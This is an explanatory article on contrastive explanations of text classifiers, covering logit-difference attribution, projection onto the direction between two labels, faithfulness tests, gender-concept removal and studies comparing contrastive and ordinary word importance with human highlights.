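# Contrastive explanations of text classifiers: why one label rather than another

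## The question "why P rather than Q?" and what word-importance scores leave open

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers to sort customers' messages by what the customer wants, and researchers have built others that sort reviews into positive and negative, or short biographies by occupation. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Researchers have developed many methods to explain these classifiers' decisions, most of which score the words of the text.

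When a classifier gets a label wrong, the person who has to fix it usually wants to know why it chose that label and not the correct one. A contrastive explanation answers a question of this form, "why P rather than Q?" Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*, call this "a natural question when a model makes an error". They also say it comes up more often now because label sets have grown longer and their labels closer in meaning (fine-grained classification), so telling a label from its near neighbours has become a large part of the task.

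### From a text to a label

A neural classifier works in two stages. An encoder first turns the text into a vector $h$, a list of several hundred numbers or more. A final layer then holds one row of weights $w_i$ for each label $i$, and multiplying that row by the vector gives a single number, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. This raw score is the label's logit. The classifier returns the label with the highest logit. To get probabilities, a function by the name of softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

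$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing the softmax probability of P by that of Q cancels their shared denominator and leaves $e^{z_P - z_Q}$. The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between the two labels' logits, regardless of the other labels' logits.

Suppose a classifier that chooses among three occupations is given this invented biography: "She finished her medical training in 1998 and operates on patients with oral tumours." It assigns a logit of 5.0 to dentist, 4.0 to surgeon and 0 to accountant. Softmax turns these into about 73 per cent for dentist, 27 per cent for surgeon and under 1 per cent for accountant, so the classifier returns "dentist". The human annotators chose "surgeon", which is therefore the gold label, the one developers treat as correct.

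### Scoring words one label at a time

The usual way to explain the output "dentist" is feature importance, which scores how much each word counts towards that label. The simplest way to compute a word's score is to mask it, which means replacing the word with a blank token, running the classifier again, and recording how far the dentist logit falls. If the largest drops are 2.0 for "medical" and 1.5 for "oral", then "medical" ranks as the most important word and "oral" as the second.

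Masking is useful because it is an experiment on the model, but the result is only as reliable as the model's handling of blanks. A classifier that was not trained on blanks might react to the unusual input rather than to the missing word. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, therefore mask words only in models such as RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. For the same reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires that the model's training cover the kinds of altered input that define the scores.

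Gradient methods instead score a word by how steeply the logit changes when the word's vector changes very slightly. LIME repeatedly deletes random words, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's weights as the scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the actual input.

All of these methods normally score words for a single label, so they answer only "why P?", as Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) point out in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. In the biography example, the scores give reasons for "dentist", but the developer wanted to know why the classifier did not choose "surgeon".

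### Fact and foil

The distinction comes from philosophy, where Peter Lipton (*Contrastive Explanation*, 1990) named P, which happened, the fact and Q, which did not, the foil. Under his Difference Condition, an answer must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". Miller (2017) quotes this condition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer AI researchers.

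Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of Smith, who has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones, who does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why he has paresis and Jones does not.

Lipton's other example is closer to debugging. A car is belching black smoke, and its owner has a complete causal account of the smoke. The account may be of little use, since many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run, and removing one of those might stop the engine. A more useful question is why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

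Miller adds that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and that the foil is whatever they had expected instead. They often leave it unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Falling back on "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help much, since Lipton had shown that this amounts to asking for all the causes of P.

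Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a hidden foil. They argue that people ask some why-questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that answering these requires the whole causal chain. But they agree that people typically ask contrastive questions about unexpected events, and a classifier's mistake is one such event.

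A mistake also removes the trouble of guessing the foil. When a classifier with a hundred labels is right, any of the other 99 could be the one the asker has in mind. When it is wrong, the output is the fact and the gold label is the obvious foil. (Gold labels contain errors as well. The engineers who worked with Battogtokh and colleagues often went back and relabelled their data after looking at a model's results. The question still makes sense in such a case, though the answer may be that the annotator slipped.)

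Lipton's condition works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. It is harder to apply to a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because there is no second thermometer. Lipton saw this problem and left open what "making the difference" means there. A single text with one wrong label resembles the thermometer case, but the classifier computes logits for both the fact and the foil from the same words, and these can be compared. The methods for classifiers use the difference between the two logits where Lipton used a difference between two histories.

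### Two labels, two texts or two models

"Why P rather than Q?" can mean several things, and work on contrastive explanation does not always use it in the same sense. Van Bouwel and Weber's scheme, which Miller reports, separates these meanings by what varies. In the biography example, the text and the model stay fixed and the contrast is between two labels. One could instead contrast two texts by asking why the model labeled one biography "dentist" and another "surgeon". *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which deals with formal logic rather than classifiers, makes the same distinction between changing the individual (why was Alice hired and not Bob?) and changing the category (why is Bob a theorist and not an AI expert?).

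The contrast can also be between two models. ContrXT, a tool that Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2022) present in *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service*, compares a classifier before and after retraining. It fits a simple set of rules to each version and identifies which rules the retrained version has gained and lost. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it showed that a retrained model used the word "bill" as a sign of the atheism group, where the old one had used "keith". Both were names of people who had written posts. This is useful to know, but it describes how a model treats a label across a whole dataset. From here on, "contrastive" refers to explanations of why one particular text got one label rather than another, which ContrXT does not provide.

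### The same two words against two foils

For the same biography, the table shows how masking each word affects all three logits. The last two columns give the drop in the dentist logit minus the drop in the foil logit, which is how much masking the word narrows the gap between the two labels.

| Word masked | Drop in dentist | Drop in surgeon | Drop in accountant | Dentist rather than accountant | Dentist rather than surgeon |
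|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| oral | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

"Medical" ranks first for dentist taken alone and for dentist against accountant. Against surgeon it scores zero because it supports both labels equally. Like the syphilis that Smith and Jones both had, it cannot explain the difference. "Oral" separates dentist from surgeon. Masking it removes dentist's lead of 1.0 and leaves both labels at 3.5, so in this example it accounts for the entire error. A developer who used the ordinary ranking to investigate the error would start with "medical" instead of "oral".

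There is a case for choosing subtraction over other formulas. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) study networks of claims that support or attack one another, where a user may ask why one claim ended up stronger than another. They set three requirements for a contrastive score that combines two ordinary scores. Swapping fact and foil should flip the sign. A factor with no effect on the foil should keep its ordinary score for the fact. Contrasts should add up through a third option, so that the score for dentist against accountant equals the score for dentist against surgeon plus the score for surgeon against accountant (for the word "medical", 2.0 = 0 + 2.0). They prove that, for ordinary scores of the usual kinds, only subtraction meets all three requirements. Their proof concerns argument networks, but the requirements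 seem just as reasonable for labels.

Words can also be scored by the drop in probability instead of the drop in logit. Masking "medical" takes dentist from 73 per cent to about 71, because the logit of its closest rival falls too, while masking "oral" takes it to about 49. "Oral" now ranks first, even though nobody has named a foil, because softmax divides by a total over all the labels. A probability therefore already compares dentist with every other label at once, weighted towards the strongest. This comes close to the contrast the developer wanted when there is a single serious rival, but with a hundred labels and five serious rivals, the score blends the comparisons, and one can't tell from it which of the five a word counted against.

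The invented numbers make the effect especially clear, but a similar effect occurs in real models. Visser and colleagues scored an image classifier's visual features by their effect on the gap between two logits. For beagle against English foxhound, a pair that the model often confuses, several important features raised both logits, and much of their effect cancelled out. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, a pair it confuses less, more of the features favoured beagle outright. Over 202 pairs of labels, removing the features that their method ranked highest moved the gap more than removing either random features or those that ordinary importance ranked highest. The advantage over ordinary importance was clearest for features that favoured the foil. Because the classifier worked on images, the result only indirectly supports claims about words.

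Subtraction also hides how a word affects each label. "Medical" scores zero against surgeon, and so would "and", but "medical" strongly affects both labels while "and" presumably affects neither. Visser and colleagues address this by reporting the effect on each logit alongside the difference. Miller would probably see less need for this, since he thinks that giving two complete explanations wastes the advantage of a contrastive question. Many methods for text report only the difference, whether they subtract scores, project the vector $h$ onto the direction that separates the two labels, or search for the smallest change that flips the output. Battogtokh and colleagues criticise these methods for leaving out how a word relates to each label.

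Naming the foil leaves other gaps in word scores, and *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2022) lists two. A method that scores the words in the text cannot identify a word whose absence mattered. For example, the biography might well have been classified as "surgeon" if it had contained the word "surgery". A score for a whole word also does not show which part of its meaning the model responded to.

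### Faithfulness, plausibility and the unstated foil

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by checking whether the explanation picks out the words that people would mark themselves. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst outcome, because people will act on it.

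When the model makes an error, the words people consider important are especially likely to differ from the words the model relied on. People asked to mark the words that settle this woman's occupation will probably mark "operates", which is a good reason for the gold label but no reason for "dentist". A faithful explanation of a mistake may well look odd, because the model's behavior was odd.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder. The common tests use masking. They remove the words that the explanation picks out to see whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words to see whether it stays the same (sufficiency). *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, relies on both tests. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*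 (2026) points out that the standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so anyone claiming that one method is more faithful than another needs to name the test.

The tests also depend on which question the explanation is supposed to answer. "Medical" is a faithful explanation of the dentist logit, because masking it lowers the logit by 2.0, more than masking "oral" does. But Jacovi and colleagues warn that people reading an explanation tend to supply their own foil, which may differ from the one the method used. A developer who knows that the gold label is "surgeon" and sees "medical" highlighted will naturally take it as the reason the classifier preferred dentist to surgeon. That reading is wrong, though it would have been right if the foil were accountant.

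## Isolating what separates two labels inside the model

Jacovi and colleagues avoid this confusion by having the user name the foil at the start. Their method first removes a word, a phrase or a more abstract property, such as the gender of the person described. It then keeps only the part of the text's vector that affects the choice between the fact and that foil, and measures how far the choice has shifted.

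### The direction between two labels

Since each logit is $w_i \cdot h$, the gap between the fact's logit and the foil's is

$$z_P - z_Q = w_P \cdot h - w_Q \cdot h = (w_P - w_Q) \cdot h = u \cdot h$$

where $u = w_P - w_Q$. This $u$ is a direction in the same space as $h$. Moving $h$ along $u$ changes the gap. Moving $h$ at right angles to $u$ leaves the gap alone, even if it raises or lowers both logits a great deal.

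Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the row of weights is (2, 1) for dentist, (2, −1) for surgeon and (0, 0) for accountant, and that the encoder turns the invented biography into $h$ = (2.25, 0.5). The logits are then 5.0, 4.0 and 0, as before. The first number in $h$ adds the same amount to the dentist and surgeon logits, so only the second separates them, and $u$ = (0, 2).

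Jacovi and colleagues project $h$ onto $u$, which means discarding everything at right angles to it:

$$h_u = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

In the example, the projection leaves (0, 0.5). Masking "medical" moves the original vector to (1.25, 0.5), which projects to the same point as before. Masking "oral" moves it to (1.75, 0), which projects to zero. The projection removes the part of the vector that "medical" affected and keeps the part through which "oral" distinguished dentist from surgeon.

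The projected vector gives dentist a logit of 0.5 and surgeon a logit of −0.5. Both numbers are new, but the gap is still 1.0. This always happens, because the discarded part is at right angles to $u$ and so contributed nothing to $u \cdot h$. (Many classifiers also add a constant to each logit. The difference between the two constants then has to be added back to the gap.)

A projected vector is only useful for comparing the two labels it was made for, because the projection does not preserve how other labels compare with them. Accountant still has a logit of 0, but it now ranks above surgeon, and a softmax over all three labels would give it 31 per cent instead of under 1 per cent.

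### The score depends only on the logit gap

To compare the two labels, Jacovi and colleagues divide the fact's probability by the sum of both labels' probabilities. A word's score is this ratio before the intervention minus the ratio after it.

The share has a simple form. The softmax total cancels again, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_P}$ gives

$$\frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} = \frac{e^{z_P}}{e^{z_P} + e^{z_Q}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_P - z_Q)}} = \sigma(z_P - z_Q)$$

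The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It equals 0.5 when the two logits are tied and approaches 1 as the fact pulls ahead. If $h'$ is the vector after the intervention, the score is

$$\sigma(u \cdot h) - \sigma(u \cdot h')$$

This formula depends only on the logit gap, which the projection doesn't change, so the score is the same with or without the projection. For masked words, one could compute the score from any classifier's probabilities without seeing its weights. The projection still helps in understanding what the score ignores, but subtracting one logit from the other is enough to isolate what separates the two labels. Visser and colleagues share the aim of Jacovi and colleagues, but they skip the projection and attribute the gap directly.

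Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also arrived at the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal values between two runs of a model, recommends this measure because it cancels anything that raises both candidate answers. The guide adds that the logit difference, unlike a probability, is a mostly linear function of the model's internal vector, so it is easy to divide among the components that add up to that vector.

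Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, divided the gap between two labels among a model's components. They gave language models twelve labelled sentences in a prompt and had them label one more. They then multiplied each component's output by the difference between the two labels' weights, after adjusting for the model's final rescaling step. In Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, the correct label led by 0.68 on average, making it about twice as probable as the other. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this lead and an earlier group contributed 0.14, while the late feed-forward layers reduced it by 0.11. Together, the components' contributions matched the model's actual gap to within 0.045 on average.

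Yet their other experiments traced the answer to the earlier group, whose output the later components largely pass on. Even an exact division of the gap along $u$ credits whichever component wrote last, so it may not show where a preference came from.

### Ranking words and ranking foils

For a given foil, the score ranks the words of the text by how much each one supports the fact over that foil. It can also rank the foils for a given word, which shows which alternatives the word helps to rule out. Ordinary feature importance does not provide this second ranking.

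A positive score means removing the word lowers the fact's share, so the word counted for the fact. A negative score means the word counted for the foil. When the model has made an error and the foil is the gold label, positive words pushed the model towards the mistake, while negative words pushed it towards the right answer but were outweighed. Suppose masking "operates" in the invented biography lowers the surgeon logit by 1.5 and leaves the other two logits unchanged, giving the word a score of −0.19. The developer learns that the model responded to "operates" and can stop looking for a reason why it missed the word.

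| Word masked | Foil | Logit gap before | Logit gap after | Dentist's share before | Dentist's share after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | surgeon | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| oral | surgeon | 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| operates | surgeon | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | −0.19 |
| medical | accountant | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.04 |
| oral | accountant | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.02 |

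The share and the raw gap rank words in the same order, because the share before masking is the same for every word in the text and the sigmoid always rises with the gap.

Foils can rank differently by the gap than by the share. Masking "oral" narrows dentist's lead over accountant by 1.5 and its lead over surgeon by 1.0, so by the gap the word counts more against accountant. By the share it counts about ten times as much against surgeon (0.23 against 0.02), because accountant was so far behind dentist that narrowing the lead by 1.5 hardly affected the outcome. A ranking of foils by share therefore mixes how strongly the word separates the labels with how close the labels were to begin with.

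The same flattening affects confident errors. If the fact has 99 per cent of the two labels' probability, its share can rise by at most 0.01, so no word can score below −0.01. A word that strongly favoured the gold label would look irrelevant. The share also breaks one of Yin and colleagues' requirements for contrastive scores, that the scores for A against B and B against C add up to the score for A against C. For "medical", dentist against surgeon scores 0 and surgeon against accountant 0.10, but dentist against accountant scores 0.04 instead of 0.10. Swapping fact and foil still flips the sign, as it should.

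The share is still useful to a developer who wants to know what would have changed the outcome. The gap is better for understanding how the model weighs its evidence. For confident errors, it seems sensible to look at both.

### A check with planted words

Nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to check whether an explanation has found them. *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) proposes training a model to make a known systematic error and then testing whether an explanation method can recover the cause. Jacovi and colleagues adapted the idea by planting words for the model to rely on, and report that their method recovered them in 98.45, 96.9 and 96.1 per cent of cases.

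These rates are high, but a planted word is among the easiest cues to find because it is designed to reveal the label. Cues in ordinary text are weaker and often overlap. If a biography mentions surgery twice, masking either mention may change little because the other remains. The check is therefore good evidence that masking and scoring work when one word determines the prediction, but weaker evidence that they work when several small influences combine to cause a mistake.

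### Negation, overlap and gender

Jacovi and colleagues also used the score to study shortcuts that models are known to learn from their training data. One of their two tasks was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Classifiers trained on this task tend to take a word like "not" as a sign of contradiction, and two sentences that share most of their words as a sign of entailment.

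The contrastive scores show which alternatives these shortcuts help rule out. For the label contradiction, negation scored 0.195 against entailment but only 0.051 against neutral. For the label entailment, overlap between the sentences scored 0.433 against neutral but only 0.006 against contradiction. The low score against contradiction makes sense, since contradictory sentences such as "the man is asleep" and "the man is not asleep" can share nearly all their words, so overlap does little to distinguish contradiction from entailment. An ordinary importance score would show that overlap matters for entailment, but not that it matters almost entirely against neutral.

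Because of the flattening described above, a score of 0.006 can correspond to very different changes in the logit gap. If the model gave entailment and contradiction equal probability, the change is negligible, about 0.02. If entailment already had 99.5 per cent of the two labels' probability, the change is about 0.8. The score therefore shows that overlap had little effect on the choice between the two labels, but the model may still have used overlap when comparing them.

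One can't mask a property like overlap or gender by blanking out a word, because it is spread over the whole text. Jacovi and colleagues removed these properties from the vector instead, using a technique that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced to test whether a model uses a property or merely encodes it. The simplest case is a concept that occupies a single direction $g$, of length 1, in the final vector. Removing that direction from $h$ reduces the logit gap by

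$$(u \cdot g)(g \cdot h)$$

A concept's effect on the choice between a label and its foil depends on how much the two labels' weights for the concept differ and how strongly the text expresses the concept. Only the difference in weights changes with the foil. A biography can therefore contain many signs of gender that have no effect on the choice between two occupations but a large effect on the choice between two others.

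The formula also shows why the order of the steps matters. Jacovi and colleagues intervene first and project afterwards. If they projected first, $g \cdot h$ would no longer reflect how much the text says about gender, and removing the concept would shrink the gap by the same proportion for every text, including those with no sign of gender.

The second task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and gender had a large effect. For paralegal against attorney, the gender concept scored 0.804. Since a share can't go above 1 or below 0, paralegal's share must have been at least 0.804 before gender was removed and at most 0.196 after. Removing gender therefore turned a clear preference for paralegal into a clear preference for attorney. The two jobs involve similar work and vocabulary, so the text gives the model less to distinguish them by, and paralegals are more often women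 than attorneys are. A developer who knew only that gender mattered for "paralegal" would not know to check it against attorney first.

The 0.804 can be trusted only to the extent that the technique removes gender and nothing else. The technique trains a simple classifier to detect a property, removes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats until detection fails. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested it on BERT, an older language model, by removing three grammatical properties and then having the model predict words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, which did more damage in two of the three tests. When the property was the grammatical relations between words, for instance, accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 9 after the targeted removal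 and to 5 after the random one. Such a result doesn't show that the model needed the property.

Those two properties had 41 and 45 possible values, and removing them took more than 750 projections each, while the third had 12 values and took 240. For the third, targeted removal did more damage than random removal, as it should (73 per cent accuracy against 90). Gender has two values in the biographies and should take far fewer projections, so the side effects are probably smaller. They could still account for part of the 0.804, because anything removed along with gender that also separated paralegals from attorneys would count towards the score. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend two newer techniques that need only one projection per value and that passed the comparison with random directions in all three tests. Rerunning the biographies with either technique would show how much of the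 0.804 is due to gender.

### What changed for the errors

Jacovi and colleagues also looked at texts that the model had misclassified, including a biography it had wrongly labelled "physician". The top phrase in the ordinary explanation was "top medicine", but with surgeon as the foil it was "patients died".

The first phrase, like "medical" in the invented example, is about as good a reason to call someone a surgeon as to call them a physician. The second is a stranger reason, since surgeons' patients die too. The developer could follow it up, for example by checking whether the physicians' biographies in the training data mention deaths more often than the surgeons' do. The explanation identifies the phrase that shifted the choice but not how the phrase relates to either label, and Battogtokh and colleagues object to this omission.

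The error analysis consists of examples like this one, without a count of how often naming the foil changed the top phrase or how often the new phrase led to the actual cause of a mistake. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, who later collected people's own highlights for such biographies, note in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) that Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the explanations help to find bias, not the quality of the explanations themselves. So the physician example shows that a contrast can change the answer, but not how much developers gain from that in general.

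The method also handles only one foil at a time. Someone who wants to know why the model chose physician over both surgeon and nurse has to make two comparisons and combine the results. Each further foil takes little extra computation, because every run on a masked text returns the logits for all the labels. But the results become hard to read, since a text of 100 words and a list of 100 labels produce 9,900 scores. For a language model that predicts the next word, every other word in the vocabulary is a possible foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) warns that erasing words one by one may become impractical with long texts and so many foils, and proposes gradients of the logit difference as a faster alternative.

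Jacovi and colleagues observed something else that bears on how much a named foil adds. When they explained a prediction against several foils in turn, one of the contrastive answers often matched the ordinary one. One would expect this if the ordinary score measures the fact's probability, which already compares the fact with every other label. For small changes in the logits, written $dz$, the probability of the fact changes by

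$$dp_P = p_P(1 - p_P)\Big[dz_P - \sum_{j \neq P} \alpha_j\, dz_j\Big], \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_P}$$

The expression in brackets is a contrast with the other labels, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. In the invented biography, surgeon has 98 per cent of the weight, so naming it as the foil hardly changes the contrast.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested this weighted contrast on image classifiers in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeating experiments from a 2022 paper. In one, they took bird photographs for which the model had a serious second choice and blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as supporting that choice. The second choice's share of the top two labels' probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with an ordinary explanation of the logit, and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. In another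 experiment, a contrast with the strongest rival alone behaved much like the weighted one, while subtracting the plain average of all the other labels behaved like the ordinary explanation of the logit.

The weighted contrast covers several foils, but its weights come from the model's probabilities, so a user can't direct it at the foil they care about. This suggests that naming the foil should add least when the model ranked the gold label second and the ordinary score already uses probabilities. It should add more when the model ranked the gold label fifth, because a probability score then mostly compares the fact with labels the user didn't ask about.

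## Do contrastive and ordinary explanations pick different words? A test on medical biographies

The example of the misclassified physician shows that naming a foil can change the top phrase of an explanation. Eberle and colleagues measured how much a foil changes explanations across whole datasets. They explained the same classifiers with and without a foil, and asked people to justify the same labels both ways. Researchers had often recommended contrastive explanations on the grounds that people explain things contrastively, but nobody had checked whether the words people mark are more like those in a contrastive explanation than those in an ordinary one.

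### One logit or the difference of two

Their main dataset was 10,000 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They also used 10,000 Wikipedia abstracts about animals in eight biological classes, and two sentiment datasets, SST2 and DynaSent, with positive and negative labels. For the biographies and the animals, they trained nine classifiers, using three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, from 30 million to 750 million parameters. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a final layer with one row of weights per label, while T5 generated the label as text.

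They scored the words with three attribution methods. Gradient × Input multiplies a word's gradient by the word's vector. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the output backwards through the layers to the words, with special rules for the parts of the model where plain gradients are misleading. Gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't distinguish words that favour the fact from words that favour the foil.

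All three methods can explain any number that the model computes. Eberle and colleagues applied them to the fact's logit, $z_P$, for an ordinary explanation and to the difference $z_P - z_Q$ for a contrastive one, without the projection that Jacovi and colleagues use. With Gradient × Input, a word's contrastive score is therefore its score for the fact minus its score for the foil. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) defines a contrastive attribution in the same way.

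Eberle and colleagues paid people to mark the words that explained the gold label in 100 of the biographies. Some annotators saw a question such as "why is this person described as a surgeon?", and others saw the same question with "rather than a dentist" added. Three people marked each text in each version, and a word counted if at least two of them chose it. The researchers then compared these words with the same number of top-scoring words from a model's explanation.

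### Half as many words, mostly the same ones

Annotators marked eight words on average when they had no foil and four when they had one. In a biography of a surgeon who trained in facial plastic surgery and head and neck surgery, annotators without a foil marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology", among other words. Those who had to explain why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician left both out. It makes sense to leave out "medical degree", since physicians have one too.

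The instructions account for at least some of the difference. Both groups had to mark every word that answered the question, but the group with a foil also had to leave out words that pointed to the other occupation, so it was likely to mark fewer words.

Eberle and colleagues measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between the two versions of the question, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. These values may look low for people who supposedly marked the same words, but kappa also falls when one side marks more words than the other. Suppose that a biography has 60 words and that the four words marked with a foil are all among the eight marked without one. The two sets of highlights then agree on 56 of the 60 words, or 93.3 per cent, where chance alone would give 81.8 per cent, so

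$$\kappa = \frac{0.933 - 0.818}{1 - 0.818} \approx 0.63$$

The observed values are therefore roughly what we would expect if people given a foil mostly left out words and seldom chose new ones. They are also similar to the agreement among annotators who answered the same version of the question.

Agreement was highest for dentists and lowest for physicians. Biographies of dentists always contained a specialised word such as "dental", which the annotators always marked. For physicians, the best clues were often "medical" and "medicine", but these words appeared in only half of the biographies, and annotators marked them in 60 to 70 per cent of those. Physicians were also the hardest for RoBERTa to classify.

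### How similar the models' explanations were

For the models, Eberle and colleagues ranked all the words of a text by ordinary score and again by contrastive score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Classifier | Biographies: small, base, large | Animals: small, base, large |
|---|---|---|
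| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

For RoBERTa, the foil made little difference to the overall ranking of words. But a correlation over all the words can stay high even when the top words change, and those are the ones a developer looks at first. In a 60-word text, if the most important word fell to twentieth place and the next 19 each moved up one, the correlation would still be 0.99. In one biography of a nurse that Eberle and colleagues picked by hand, the top word was "worked" in the ordinary explanation and "abortion" in the contrastive one.

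The foil also made little difference in the comparison with people's highlights, which looks only at the top words. Across all five occupations, contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed with the highlights about equally well, and kappa differed by at most 0.06. Contrastive explanations had no clear advantage even when people had been given a foil. Agreement with human highlights therefore gives little reason to choose one kind of explanation over the other. The two kinds may still have picked different words, because two different sets of words can overlap equally with a third.

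Matching human highlights is a doubtful way to choose between explanations. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked newer language models to name the important words in the same 100 biographies. Before any further training, the words that Llama-3-8B named matched people's highlights better than its best attribution scores did. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 60 and 46, compared with 22 for random words. Yet across their three datasets, Fayyaz and colleagues found that attribution scores reflected the models' decisions more faithfully. In the biographies, people never marked gendered words, but such words appeared among the models' top five, most often for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the most uneven gender balance. An explanation that left these words out would match people's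 highlights better but give a developer less information.

### Why a foil adds almost nothing with two labels

On the sentiment datasets, the top words of the contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two labels, LRP already explains one label in contrast to the other.

The way classifiers learn supports this. Suppose that training shows the model a text whose gold label is P. With a learning rate $\eta$, the standard training step changes the two rows of weights in the final layer by

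$$\Delta w_P = \eta\,(1 - p_P)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_Q = -\eta\, p_Q\, h$$

With two labels, $p_Q = 1 - p_P$, so the two changes are equal and opposite. The sum $w_P + w_Q$ therefore never moves from its starting value, which is usually close to zero, while the difference $w_P - w_Q$ grows. The fact's logit can be split into these two parts:

$$z_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_P - z_Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_P + w_Q)\cdot h$$

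If the second part stays small, the fact's logit is about half the gap. Each word's ordinary score is then about half its contrastive score, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

With more labels, the changes to all the rows still add up to zero, so the logits tend to add up to something small. The changes cancel only approximately under common training methods, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. The fact's logit is then roughly proportional to its lead over the average of the other labels' logits. This would explain why Eriksson and colleagues found that subtracting the plain average of the other labels made so little difference. With five occupations, an ordinary explanation of "nurse" already contrasts it with the average of the other four, and naming a foil replaces that average with one of them.

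T5 picks each piece of the label's name from its whole vocabulary instead of using a final layer with five rows, so its logit for "nurse" is not balanced against four other occupations. A word that leads T5 to write a medical job title could raise the logits of both "nurse" and "surgeon", and subtracting one from the other would remove that shared effect. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for explaining language models' errors by the difference between two logits. The shared effect may be why T5 had the lowest correlations on the biographies. It can't fully explain the differences between models, because GPT-2 had the same kind of final layer as RoBERTa and still had much lower correlations.

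*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports similar figures for generative models, but they are hard to interpret. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain a language model's answers to 120 questions. The rankings for a word's logit and for the logarithm of its probability correlated at only 0.57. Using the probability adds a contrast, since it compares the word with the entire vocabulary, but some of the disagreement may come from the method instead. The rankings for the probability and for its logarithm correlated even less, at 0.47, although both involve the same contrast. These two measures give different weights to the points along the path that Integrated Gradients follows.

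### Why certainty makes the explanations alike

For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain of its label. Eberle and colleagues measured certainty as the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels, and reported correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between this gap and the similarity of the LRP explanations.

This happens because a contrastive explanation subtracts the foil's scores from those of the predicted label. If the model is certain that someone is a dentist, probably few words in the text support the foil, so there is little to subtract. In the invented biography, the scores for dentist against accountant were the same as those for dentist alone. If the model gives dentist and surgeon similar probabilities, many words probably support both, and subtracting the surgeon scores can change how the words rank.

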